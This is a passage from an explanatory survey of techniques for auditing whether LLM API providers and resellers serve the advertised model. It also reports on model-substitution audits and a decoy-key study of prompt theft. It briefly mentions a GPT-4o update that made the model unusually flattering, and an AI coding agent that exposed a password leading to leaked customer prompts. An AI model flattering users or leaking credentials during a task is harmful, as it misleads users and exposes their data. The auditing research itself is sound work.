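That 70% may not reflect real ability, because many of the composites were easy to identify. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the whole test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The match with GPT-4's results doesn't prove that it worked this way. When Chen and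 colleagues read eight of the March answers, they judged the reasoning mostly sound, and seven of the eight conclusions were right. But the test can't show that the June version was worse at arithmetic.

GPT-4's behaviour did change, and this could harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June answers were correct, compared with 52% in March. Software that ran GPT-4's code as it arrived would have broken, even though the code had improved.

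Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to 1,506 opinion questions changed between its March and June versions. Some of the difference between any two sets of answers is chance, so they also ran each version twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, far fewer than changed with the update.

The March and June versions were snapshots with different names, so the study measured the effect of an announced update. It doesn't show whether a provider changes a model without changing its name. To test for that, an auditor has to query the same endpoint repeatedly. The auditor doesn't need to check whether the answers are right, because any lasting shift in their distribution counts as a change. Benchmark scores can then help judge whether the change matters.

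### Testing often enough to catch a change

All the tests described so far can also compare an endpoint with its own earlier behavior, and other tests were designed to do this. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in psycholinguistic features of the text, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026). Testing often is difficult. DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five model APIs four times a day, and its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

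Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tested an unchanged endpoint every hour would get about 438 a year. A continuous monitor therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a single audit, and a stricter threshold reduces the power to detect real changes unless each test gathers more information.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

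Token probabilities supply that extra information. Suppose a change raises the probability of one word from 0.50 to 0.51. An auditor who counts answers would need about 39,000 from before the change and 39,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same change moves the word's logprob from −0.693 to −0.673. If the reported logprob varies by about 0.01 between requests, ten responses from each period are enough.

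Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this idea. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens, up to 20 of them depending on the provider. The auditor repeats this N times in each period and averages every token's logprob. The test statistic S is the average absolute gap between the two periods. For three tokens it might look like this:

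| Token | Average logprob before | Average logprob now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.51 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| Hi | −1.20 | −1.08 | 0.12 |
| It | −2.41 | −2.71 | 0.30 |

Here S = (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.30)/3 = 0.16. If a token drops off the list in some response, the auditor gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The auditor then gets a p-value by shuffling the responses between the two periods and recomputing S, as in Gao and colleagues' permutation procedure.

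One output token from one short prompt can be enough to detect a change, because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights and so leaves some trace in the output for almost any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the letter "x".

#### How small a change it detects

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They report each method's AUC, the probability that an altered model looks more different from the original than a second sample of the original does. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

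| Method | AUC | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

The overall gap between the first two methods is small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The difference is clearer for slight changes. Logprob tracking still reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers deleted about 0.1% of the weights, the smallest share they tried. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions required deleting about 6% of the weights and the Hamming test 50%. The yearly costs assume one request per prompt each hour, and each laboratory test compared ten responses with ten others, so detecting a change with the same certainty would take about ten hours.

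All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a few small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. One ordinary fine-tuning step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step did.

#### The same weights on different machines

Logprobs can also change when the model hasn't. Cai and colleagues ran the same weights under greedy decoding on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs and in different serving software, including several versions of one program. They compared the logprobs of the first 20 tokens that the outputs shared and found differences even in the earliest tokens. They expect more variation in busy commercial services, which process many requests together. They still consider logprobs the strongest signal available to an outsider without the provider's help, but not accurate enough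 for a reliable verdict.

Checking for identical logprobs would therefore flag endpoints whose model hasn't changed, which is why Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. Averaging removes temporary variation, such as the effect of other customers' requests, but not lasting shifts, so the test may flag a provider that moves a model to new GPUs without changing its weights. The researchers accept this, arguing that any systematic change can affect reproducibility. A customer who only wants to detect substitution would count it as a false alarm.

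Their laboratory results may also overstate how sensitive the test is on real services. They imitated other customers' traffic by mixing in random requests, but ran everything on one type of GPU. A provider that spreads requests over several types would return noisier logprobs, which could hide a small change.

#### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each test compared one set of 24 hourly responses with the next. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

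An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, far more than the slight differences in the laboratory tests. The count of 37 therefore probably leaves out many small changes. It would also miss a gradual switch, because if a provider moved its traffic to a new version evenly over two weeks, neighbouring days would differ by only a fourteenth of the full shift.

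Some of the 37 changes are less serious than they sound. One altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because the provider adjusted its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Two others appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint, so the researchers counted them twice.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes. The 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API showed none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, although that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. When the researchers asked providers about earlier findings, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without an explanation from the provider, a suspected change might be a new model, a new system prompt or new GPUs.

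The method works only where the API returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs. An API can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

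Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text and aims to be nearly as sensitive. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

When two tokens' logits are tied, their probabilities at a low temperature are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose a change raises one token's logit by 0.01 relative to the other's. The table gives that token's probability before and after the change, first for a tied prompt and then for one where its logit was already 2 higher.

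| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

With the clear favourite, lowering the temperature removes the little evidence there was, because the model gives the same answer every time. With the tie, it magnifies the change. The researchers prove this in general with a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far a small change in the weights moves the output probabilities compared with the random variation in sampling. For a prompt with two candidate tokens, their formula reduces to

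signal per answer = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where p is the probability of the first token, d the change in the gap between the two logits, and T the temperature. For an exact tie, p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal vanishes. With a tie and d = 0.01, an auditor would need about 250,000 answers at T = 1 to detect the change four times in five, but only about 25 at T = 0.01.

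Exact ties between logits are common, even though logits can take so many values that ties should be almost impossible. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding and to small run-to-run variations in serving. These variations are a nuisance for most audits, but they also make ties visible at temperature 0, where the software doesn't sample at random. If a provider switched to the slower software that always adds numbers in the same order, every tied prompt would presumably settle on one answer, and a monitor would report a change although the weights were the same.

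#### Finding the ties and watching them

The auditor first sends many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. The auditor then picks five of these prompts and collects 50 answers to each as the reference. Every later check collects three new answers per prompt, 15 in all.

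The auditor compares the two sets using the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their answer frequencies. If the reference answers split evenly between "A" and "B", three new answers of "A" are at a distance of 0.5, and two of "A" and one of "B" are at 0.17. An unchanged endpoint gives three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

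In laboratory tests on altered versions of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The Hamming test, which the researchers also ran at temperature 0 to make the comparison fair, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 for $67. The new method's AUC was 0.87 when the change to be detected was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for ties on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers, using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint. They found at least one tie on 76% of endpoints, or 78% if they included endpoints that return text only after some reasoning. A prompt that produced a tie at one provider was more likely to produce one at another provider of the same model (odds ratio 2.4), but hardly more likely to produce one with a different model (odds ratio 1.07).

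They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog independently supports one of these cases. Its entry for 29 January 2026 records that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two other changes, on endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time Together redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and the researchers suspect a similar swap.

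Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second study chose cheap endpoints and used a different threshold. Both studies show that an endpoint's answers can change while its name stays the same for months.

#### Where both methods stop working

Both methods depend on settings that providers can withdraw, so neither is much use on GPT-6 Astra. An API without logprobs gives the auditor nothing to track, and without a low temperature, a prompt that produces a tie is no more sensitive than any other. Models that hide their reasoning also keep the auditor from seeing the first token, which is why Chauvin and colleagues had to give up on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints.

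Partial substitution also weakens both tests. If a full swap would shift the average logprobs by 2.0, a substitute that answered one request in ten would shift them by 0.2, well below the 1.0 that the researchers required for a live alarm. The auditor could do better by looking at each response separately, since about a tenth of them would have quite different logprobs. With tied prompts, the same substitute, if it always answered "A", would raise the share of "A" answers from 50% to 55%, a change too small to detect with 15 answers. Pooling checks over many weeks might make it detectable, as long as the provider started substituting after the auditor took the reference.

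### What a full set of logits reveals

An API that returned every logit would give the auditor much stronger evidence. A language model ends with a matrix that turns a list of d numbers, its internal summary of the text so far, into one logit for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. In large models d is typically a few thousand and v is often more than 100,000. Since d numbers determine all the logits, the logits can vary in only d independent directions, so they lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. The position of that subspace depends on the final matrix.

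A toy model with three tokens and d = 2 might have a final matrix that makes the third logit equal the sum of the first two for every prompt. It could produce the logits (2, 1, 3) or (0.5, −1, −0.5), but never (2, 1, 2.5). An auditor who saw (2, 1, 2.5) would know that the final matrix had changed, without sending the same prompt twice.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed in 2024 that logits expose a model in this way, and Cai and colleagues explain how to use this in an audit. The auditor collects the logits for many different prompts as the columns of a matrix, then uses singular value decomposition to find the independent directions in the data and how much the data vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the first d directions, which define the subspace that serves as the model's signature. Logprobs work too, because converting logits to logprobs only shifts all the logits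 in one response by the same amount.

Cai and colleagues expect that monitoring the subspace would reveal hidden system prompts, fine-tuning and complete substitution. But a system prompt changes the d numbers and not the final matrix, so it would show up as different logits within the same subspace. Fine-tuning that left the final matrix unchanged would look the same. Logits that leave the subspace would therefore rule out a change of prompt as the whole explanation.

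The method needs more than d logits from a single response. Any 20 logprobs would fit somewhere in a subspace with thousands of dimensions, so the short lists that some APIs return are no use on their own. For a while, researchers could work around this with a setting called logit bias, which lets customers add a number to a token's logit. If the most likely token has a logprob of −0.5, and a rare one appears on the list at −0.7 after a bias of +10, the rare token's true logit is 10.2 below the most likely one's. Repeating this for every token reconstructs the full set. At four tokens per request, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 25,000 requests for one prompt.

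Large providers have since restricted logit bias. Cai and colleagues found no well-known provider that offered full logprobs, and they consider the method impractical for now.

### When the name stays the same

To say that an endpoint has changed is to assume that its model name once stood for one definite system. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that for hosted models it often doesn't, even when nobody intends to deceive. A provider may update the weights, system prompts, safety filters, decoding settings, serving software or hardware behind a name on its own schedule. It may also serve different versions to different regions or groups of users. They cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

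They compare this with ordinary software, where a security report gives the exact versions that contain a flaw, and anyone can compute a hash (a short code that changes if any part of a file does) to check whether they have the same file. A name has what they call referential stability if it leads to the same configuration for everyone in the relevant context, such as a period of time or a region. A statement like "this model refuses 95% of harmful requests" implies both that evaluators measured 95% on some system and that a customer who uses the name today will reach that system. The measurement can be correct even if the name now leads to a different system.

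When the second claim fails, a researcher who can't reproduce a published result doesn't know whether the result was wrong, the method differed or the model changed. A regulator that has certified a model can't tell when the certificate stops applying. The argument also applies to whether two providers offering a model under one name serve the same model, which is the question most audits begin with.

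Ristea and Mavroudis studied system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns with some responses and describes as identifying the configuration that served the request, to see whether providers already supply a stable reference. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, always sending the same prompt from the same account with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.

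| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated names, which customers use to pin one version, returned dozens of codes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code can't serve as a stable reference, which seems right. They go further and say that this much variation is enough to defeat audits that treat the distribution of answers as a stand-in for the model. But they compared codes, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't document precisely what the code means, so two codes might stand for different software or for two identical groups of machines.

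The logprob study by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that much of the variation is harmless. It tracked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and found no change large enough to report, though it covered an earlier period and used a high threshold. The codes are also less random than the totals suggest. Of the 129 codes for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, 121 also appeared under the plain name gpt-4o, which OpenAI documents as pointing to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name.

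Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that outsiders monitor behaviour continuously. They suggest publishing some test prompts so others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest private and replacing them from time to time. If the answers to the private prompts change but the answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted its answers to the published test.

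## What audits of commercial services have found

To find out how many providers serve the model they name, researchers have bought access to commercial services and compared the answers with those from a trusted reference. Three such studies, published between 2024 and 2026, found many mismatches but could not establish their causes. Where the cause is known, either the company explained its own fault or security researchers tracked what happened to the prompts.

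### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues bought answers from 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that served the 8B or 70B version of Llama-3 or Llama-3.1. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers on their own machines. They asked every endpoint to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, and also gave nearly all the 8B endpoints 20 programming tasks and 20 chat requests.

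The researchers then compared the two sets of answers with their Hamming test, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half the time.

| Company | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
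| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance would produce about 0.3 flags among 31 endpoints. Even at 5%, it would produce about 1.6, and the probability of 11 or more would be about one in six million. The 11 flags are therefore strong evidence that most of the flagged endpoints differed from the reference.

The evidence about why the outputs differed is much weaker. The researchers printed three answers from Perplexity's Llama-3-8B to a request to continue a passage about a book of interviews. All three gave the same publisher and year, while the reference model's answers named two different publishers and dates or none at all. Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have at the requested temperature of 1. A provider serving the correct weights could produce that effect by ignoring the temperature setting or applying a tight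 top-p cutoff.

Gao and colleagues also measured how large the differences were. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's endpoint was about as far from the real Llama-3-8B as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't show what caused it, and it predicts quality only moderately well. On the programming tasks, the distance between two providers accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them.

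A mistake in the reference answers could also have produced flags. Chat models receive each request inside a template of standard text, and the default template for Llama-3.1 includes the current date. The researchers noticed that the APIs' token counts fit the older Llama-3 template instead, so they used that one for their reference answers. An auditor who missed this might have blamed providers for a difference in formatting.

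Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Together had disclosed that it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. At these settings, the test seldom detects an 8-bit copy of a small model, so a quantized model can pass. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the team did not share its results with any audited company before publication. Testing only on Wikipedia passages would have flagged eight endpoints, and the other three that failed did so only on the programming or chat tasks. The researchers tested the 70B models only on Wikipedia passages, so they may have missed some differences in those models.

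A flag therefore means that the endpoint's answers differ from those of the published weights under the tested settings. It doesn't show that the provider saved money, meant to deceive anyone or served a worse model. The figure of 11 out of 31 applies to the summer of 2024, and Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the study was still under way.

### Unofficial resellers

Closed models raise a different problem because many customers can't buy them from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China, for example, so resellers offer access instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs, defined as services that sell access in restricted regions using their own credentials and don't document where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

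To find such resellers, the researchers started with papers from the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences. Of 2,113 papers with published code, 92 used language-model APIs, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until they found no more. They identified 17 services that 187 research papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

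The team audited three of the services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that offered all the models they wanted to test. They bought access to eight models from each, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their findings about model identity apply only to these endpoints.

#### What the fingerprints matched

The researchers identified each endpoint with LLMmap, the eight-question fingerprinting tool, after adding newer models to its library. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the nearest fingerprint belonged to a different model from the one advertised:

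| Advertised model | Resellers | Nearest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Another three endpoints matched the right model, but their fingerprints were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official API's was.

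Six of the 11 mismatches, those in the first four rows, look like a cheaper service sold under a better name. The four in the last three rows look like the reverse, since GPT-4o costs more than GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 costs more than GPT-5-mini, and Google charged more for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for 2.0 Flash. A reseller would have little reason to make these swaps on purpose. It might have pooled its accounts carelessly, or LLMmap might have failed to distinguish closely related models.

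The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model that should do far worse than GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. But these two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap should have lowered the scores more. The endpoints' fingerprints also fit poorly, at distances of 21 and 23.5, compared with 13 for the official GPT-5. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its library, so it may have picked GLM-4-9B only because nothing there was close. The Hamming test found that both endpoints differed from the official API, so something had probably changed, but the identification of GLM-4-9B as the substitute is unreliable.

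The evidence that reseller H served Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because the Hamming test also rejected the endpoint on science and mathematics questions and its AIME score fell sharply. Tested separately, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% on AIME, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini. The two models were less than 2 points apart on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, so a customer who checked the endpoint with that benchmark might not have noticed a swap.

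Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints whose models they knew, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one false mismatch would be expected among 24 endpoints. But the test endpoints served models that were in LLMmap's library, and the check does not cover resellers that add system prompts or change the sampling settings. When Fang and colleagues varied those conditions, LLMmap raised false alarms in most trials without a substitution. The false-alarm rate for the 24 endpoints is therefore probably above 3%, by an unknown amount.

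#### When the tests disagree

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee normal performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 84% at the official API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. However, the three scores were within one point of each other, which suggests a common cause. The resellers may have bought from the same supplier, or their software may have mishandled one of the researchers' settings in the same way.

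Gemini 2.5 Pro at reseller A passed the fingerprint check, and its AIME answers passed the Hamming test, but its accuracy on those problems was 40 points below the official API's. A single pass can therefore be weak evidence that a reseller's service matches the official one. Across all the resellers, models and question sets, however, the Hamming test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, against about three expected by chance.

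#### What the resellers charged

Zhang and colleagues found three pricing patterns among the mismatched endpoints. Reseller A charged more than seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It sold GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers matched a cheap open-weight model. Reseller H added 9% to the official price of GPT-4o-mini, but the answers matched Qwen2.5-7B. In the Gemini case, the apparent substitute was more expensive than Gemini 2.0 Flash at Google's own prices, so the reseller's margin came from the markup, whichever model it served. The researchers, however, describe this case as selling a cheaper model at a premium.

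In a regression over the 24 endpoints, accuracy loss also had no significant relationship with the ratio of the reseller's price to the official price (p = 0.49). Zhang and colleagues say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but with only 24 endpoints at three resellers, it is safer to say they found no evidence for it.

The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one model's name whose answers match another model's, and they state that such a mismatch does not establish intent. They didn't contact the resellers because that might have changed how the endpoints behaved. By the time they finished writing, four of the 17 services had closed.

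### Ten gateways

Gateways, a broader category than shadow APIs, offer many developers' models through one account, and some operate openly as a convenience for software companies. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten gateways, without naming them, in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

The researchers wrote 55 questions on competition mathematics, hard science, geography and recent events. Each model had to return its reasoning as a list of steps, followed by the answer, in a fixed format. For each reply, the researchers recorded features such as whether the answer was right, how many steps it took and how long it was. They collected 12 replies per question from the developers' own APIs for each of 24 models, then trained a classifier for each model to distinguish its replies from all the others. On new replies from the official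 APIs, the classifiers had an average F1 score (which counts both misses and false matches) of 0.97 out of 1. When tested on five models that were missing from the training data, the classifiers never mistook them for a known model.

Each gateway then answered every question five times, giving 275 replies per model. The table gives the share that the classifier recognised as the claimed model:

| Claimed model | Official API | Gateways selling it | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway | Gateways below 80% |
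|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 47% | 95% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 13% | 97% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 55% | 96% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 6 | 58% | 97% | 3 |

These recognition rates don't necessarily show what share of a gateway's answers are genuine. A gateway with a 13% recognition rate for GPT-5 could be serving the real model more than 13% of the time. The classifier's features include correctness and the number of reasoning steps, and a gateway can change both without changing the model, for example by lowering the reasoning effort or adding a system prompt. The researchers trained and checked their classifiers only on official APIs and have no measurements from a gateway known to be honest, so it is unknown how low an honest gateway's recognition rate might fall. Lin and colleagues accordingly write that the gateways "may" be routing requests to other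 models, an explanation that is more plausible at 13% than at 80%.

The gateway with the 13% score also had the lowest GPT-4o score and the most erratic response times. Slow or irregular responses could come from a gateway that switches between models, a busy server or a poor connection, and the researchers measured response times from only one location.

#### Long conversations

Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations through each gateway. They gave the model an identity and a user preference early on, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both again at the end. A gateway that drops old messages to save money, or switches to a weaker model, should fail more often. GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks through the official API but only six through one of the gateways.

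The same test gave a confusing result for GPT-4o-mini, which passed only three of the ten checks in the last two turns on OpenAI's own API but eight through one gateway. Better recall than on the official service is also a sign that something differs, but it is little evidence of cheating. The researchers also counted the different system_fingerprint codes returned in each conversation and treated a change as a possible sign of switching. Ristea and Mavroudis later found that OpenAI itself returned dozens of codes for one dated model, which makes that signal look weak.

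#### Bills

The gateway study's clearest findings concern billing, which customers can check against published prices without statistical inference about hidden weights. Lin and colleagues multiplied each gateway's reported token usage by its published prices and compared the result with the actual charge. Eight of the ten gateways charged the correct amount for GPT-4o. One overcharged by 7.6%, and another by 63%, charging $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81.

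The billing check relies on the gateway's own token count. One gateway reported 365,000 output tokens for questions that took about 201,000 through the official API. It passed because its charge was correct for the number it reported. Its answers may have been longer, or it may have inflated the count.

### A fault that the developer explained

A mismatch can arise by accident, as happened in Anthropic's service. In a September 2025 post-mortem, the company said that from 5 August a routing bug had sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave some customers worse answers. A load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another fault in the same weeks occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said that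 it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

To an outside auditor, this misrouting would have looked like partial substitution, with the share of affected requests, ρ, rising from 0.008 to 0.16. At the start, an audit of 200 independent requests would have included one or two misrouted answers on average, and one audit in five would have included none. The maximum mean discrepancy is proportional to ρ², so even in the worst hour it would have been only about 2.6% of the distance between the normal and the faulty service.

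Requests from one customer weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep sending them to the same kind of server, so an auditor with one account might have received many bad answers or none. Spreading the requests over several accounts would have given a better estimate of the share of bad answers. Anthropic also runs the official endpoint for its own model, so an outsider would have needed a record of that endpoint's answers from before 5 August for comparison.

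### Following the prompts instead of the answers

Unlike the audits described so far, which examine an endpoint's responses, a 2026 audit by the security company Dragos examined what happened to the prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of decoy AWS keys (passwords for Amazon's cloud service) that gave access only to an empty account.

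The method needs hardly any statistics. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that each secret existed in a single prompt, so anyone who used it must have had access to that prompt. One login with a decoy key is enough to show this, whereas an output test needs hundreds of answers and can still raise a false alarm. But the method detects only copies that somebody acts on, so a provider that stored every prompt and never opened the links would pass.

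The decoys revealed signs of compromise at three or more hosting companies. Attackers stole a couple of hundred of the AWS keys, tested some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, because the same systems processed those prompts and the decoys.

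A request can pass through several companies, so a stolen key doesn't by itself show which of them leaked it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that HD Moore, who led the research at Dragos, sent identical requests containing secrets and links to the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to someone using the secrets. He also found that systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the requests for its models. The proportion was about two-thirds among those requests where customers had asked for no data collection or for zero data retention (a promise not to store prompts). The laboratory's systems also opened links in requests sent through some US companies that resold its models.

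Dragos published its findings on 19 November 2026, and OpenRouter responded three days later, according to *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Faisal, 2026). OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they passed new checks. It said that its own systems had not been breached and that it would regularly test with the decoy method.

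OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three companies published accounts of incidents, but Network Security Magazine notes that the Dragos report doesn't link those accounts to the removals. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a password, which let an outsider download stored prompts, while Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server.

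#### Why an output test could not see it

According to ENTER.CO, Novita admitted that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between 28 May and 11 November. Customers who had chosen Novita as the host were unknowingly sending prompts to MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed the models.

The answers, however, came from the claimed model. If the endpoint forwards a request to the developer's official service, its output distribution Q equals the claimed model's distribution P, because auditors normally use that service as the reference. Every fingerprint matches, and the maximum mean discrepancy is zero. Collecting more answers does not help, because the test flags the endpoint only as often as it flags an honest one.

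A very sensitive test might detect a small difference if Novita's servers and MiniMax's used different default settings or hardware. But the forwarded answers would be closer to the official reference, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect them. Copying a prompt and storing it elsewhere is even harder to detect because it doesn't change the answer.

*Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a service with about 880 users that sold access to Claude models at 5% to 15% of the official price. Researchers at the security company Okta say the service advertised that it pooled accounts with free promotional credit and passed each request on to one of them. If so, its answers came from the real models and should pass an identity test, though the operator could still read every prompt and Anthropic could cut off the accounts at any time. A very low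 price is therefore weak evidence that a reseller has swapped the model, since the reseller may be getting the real one cheaply.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

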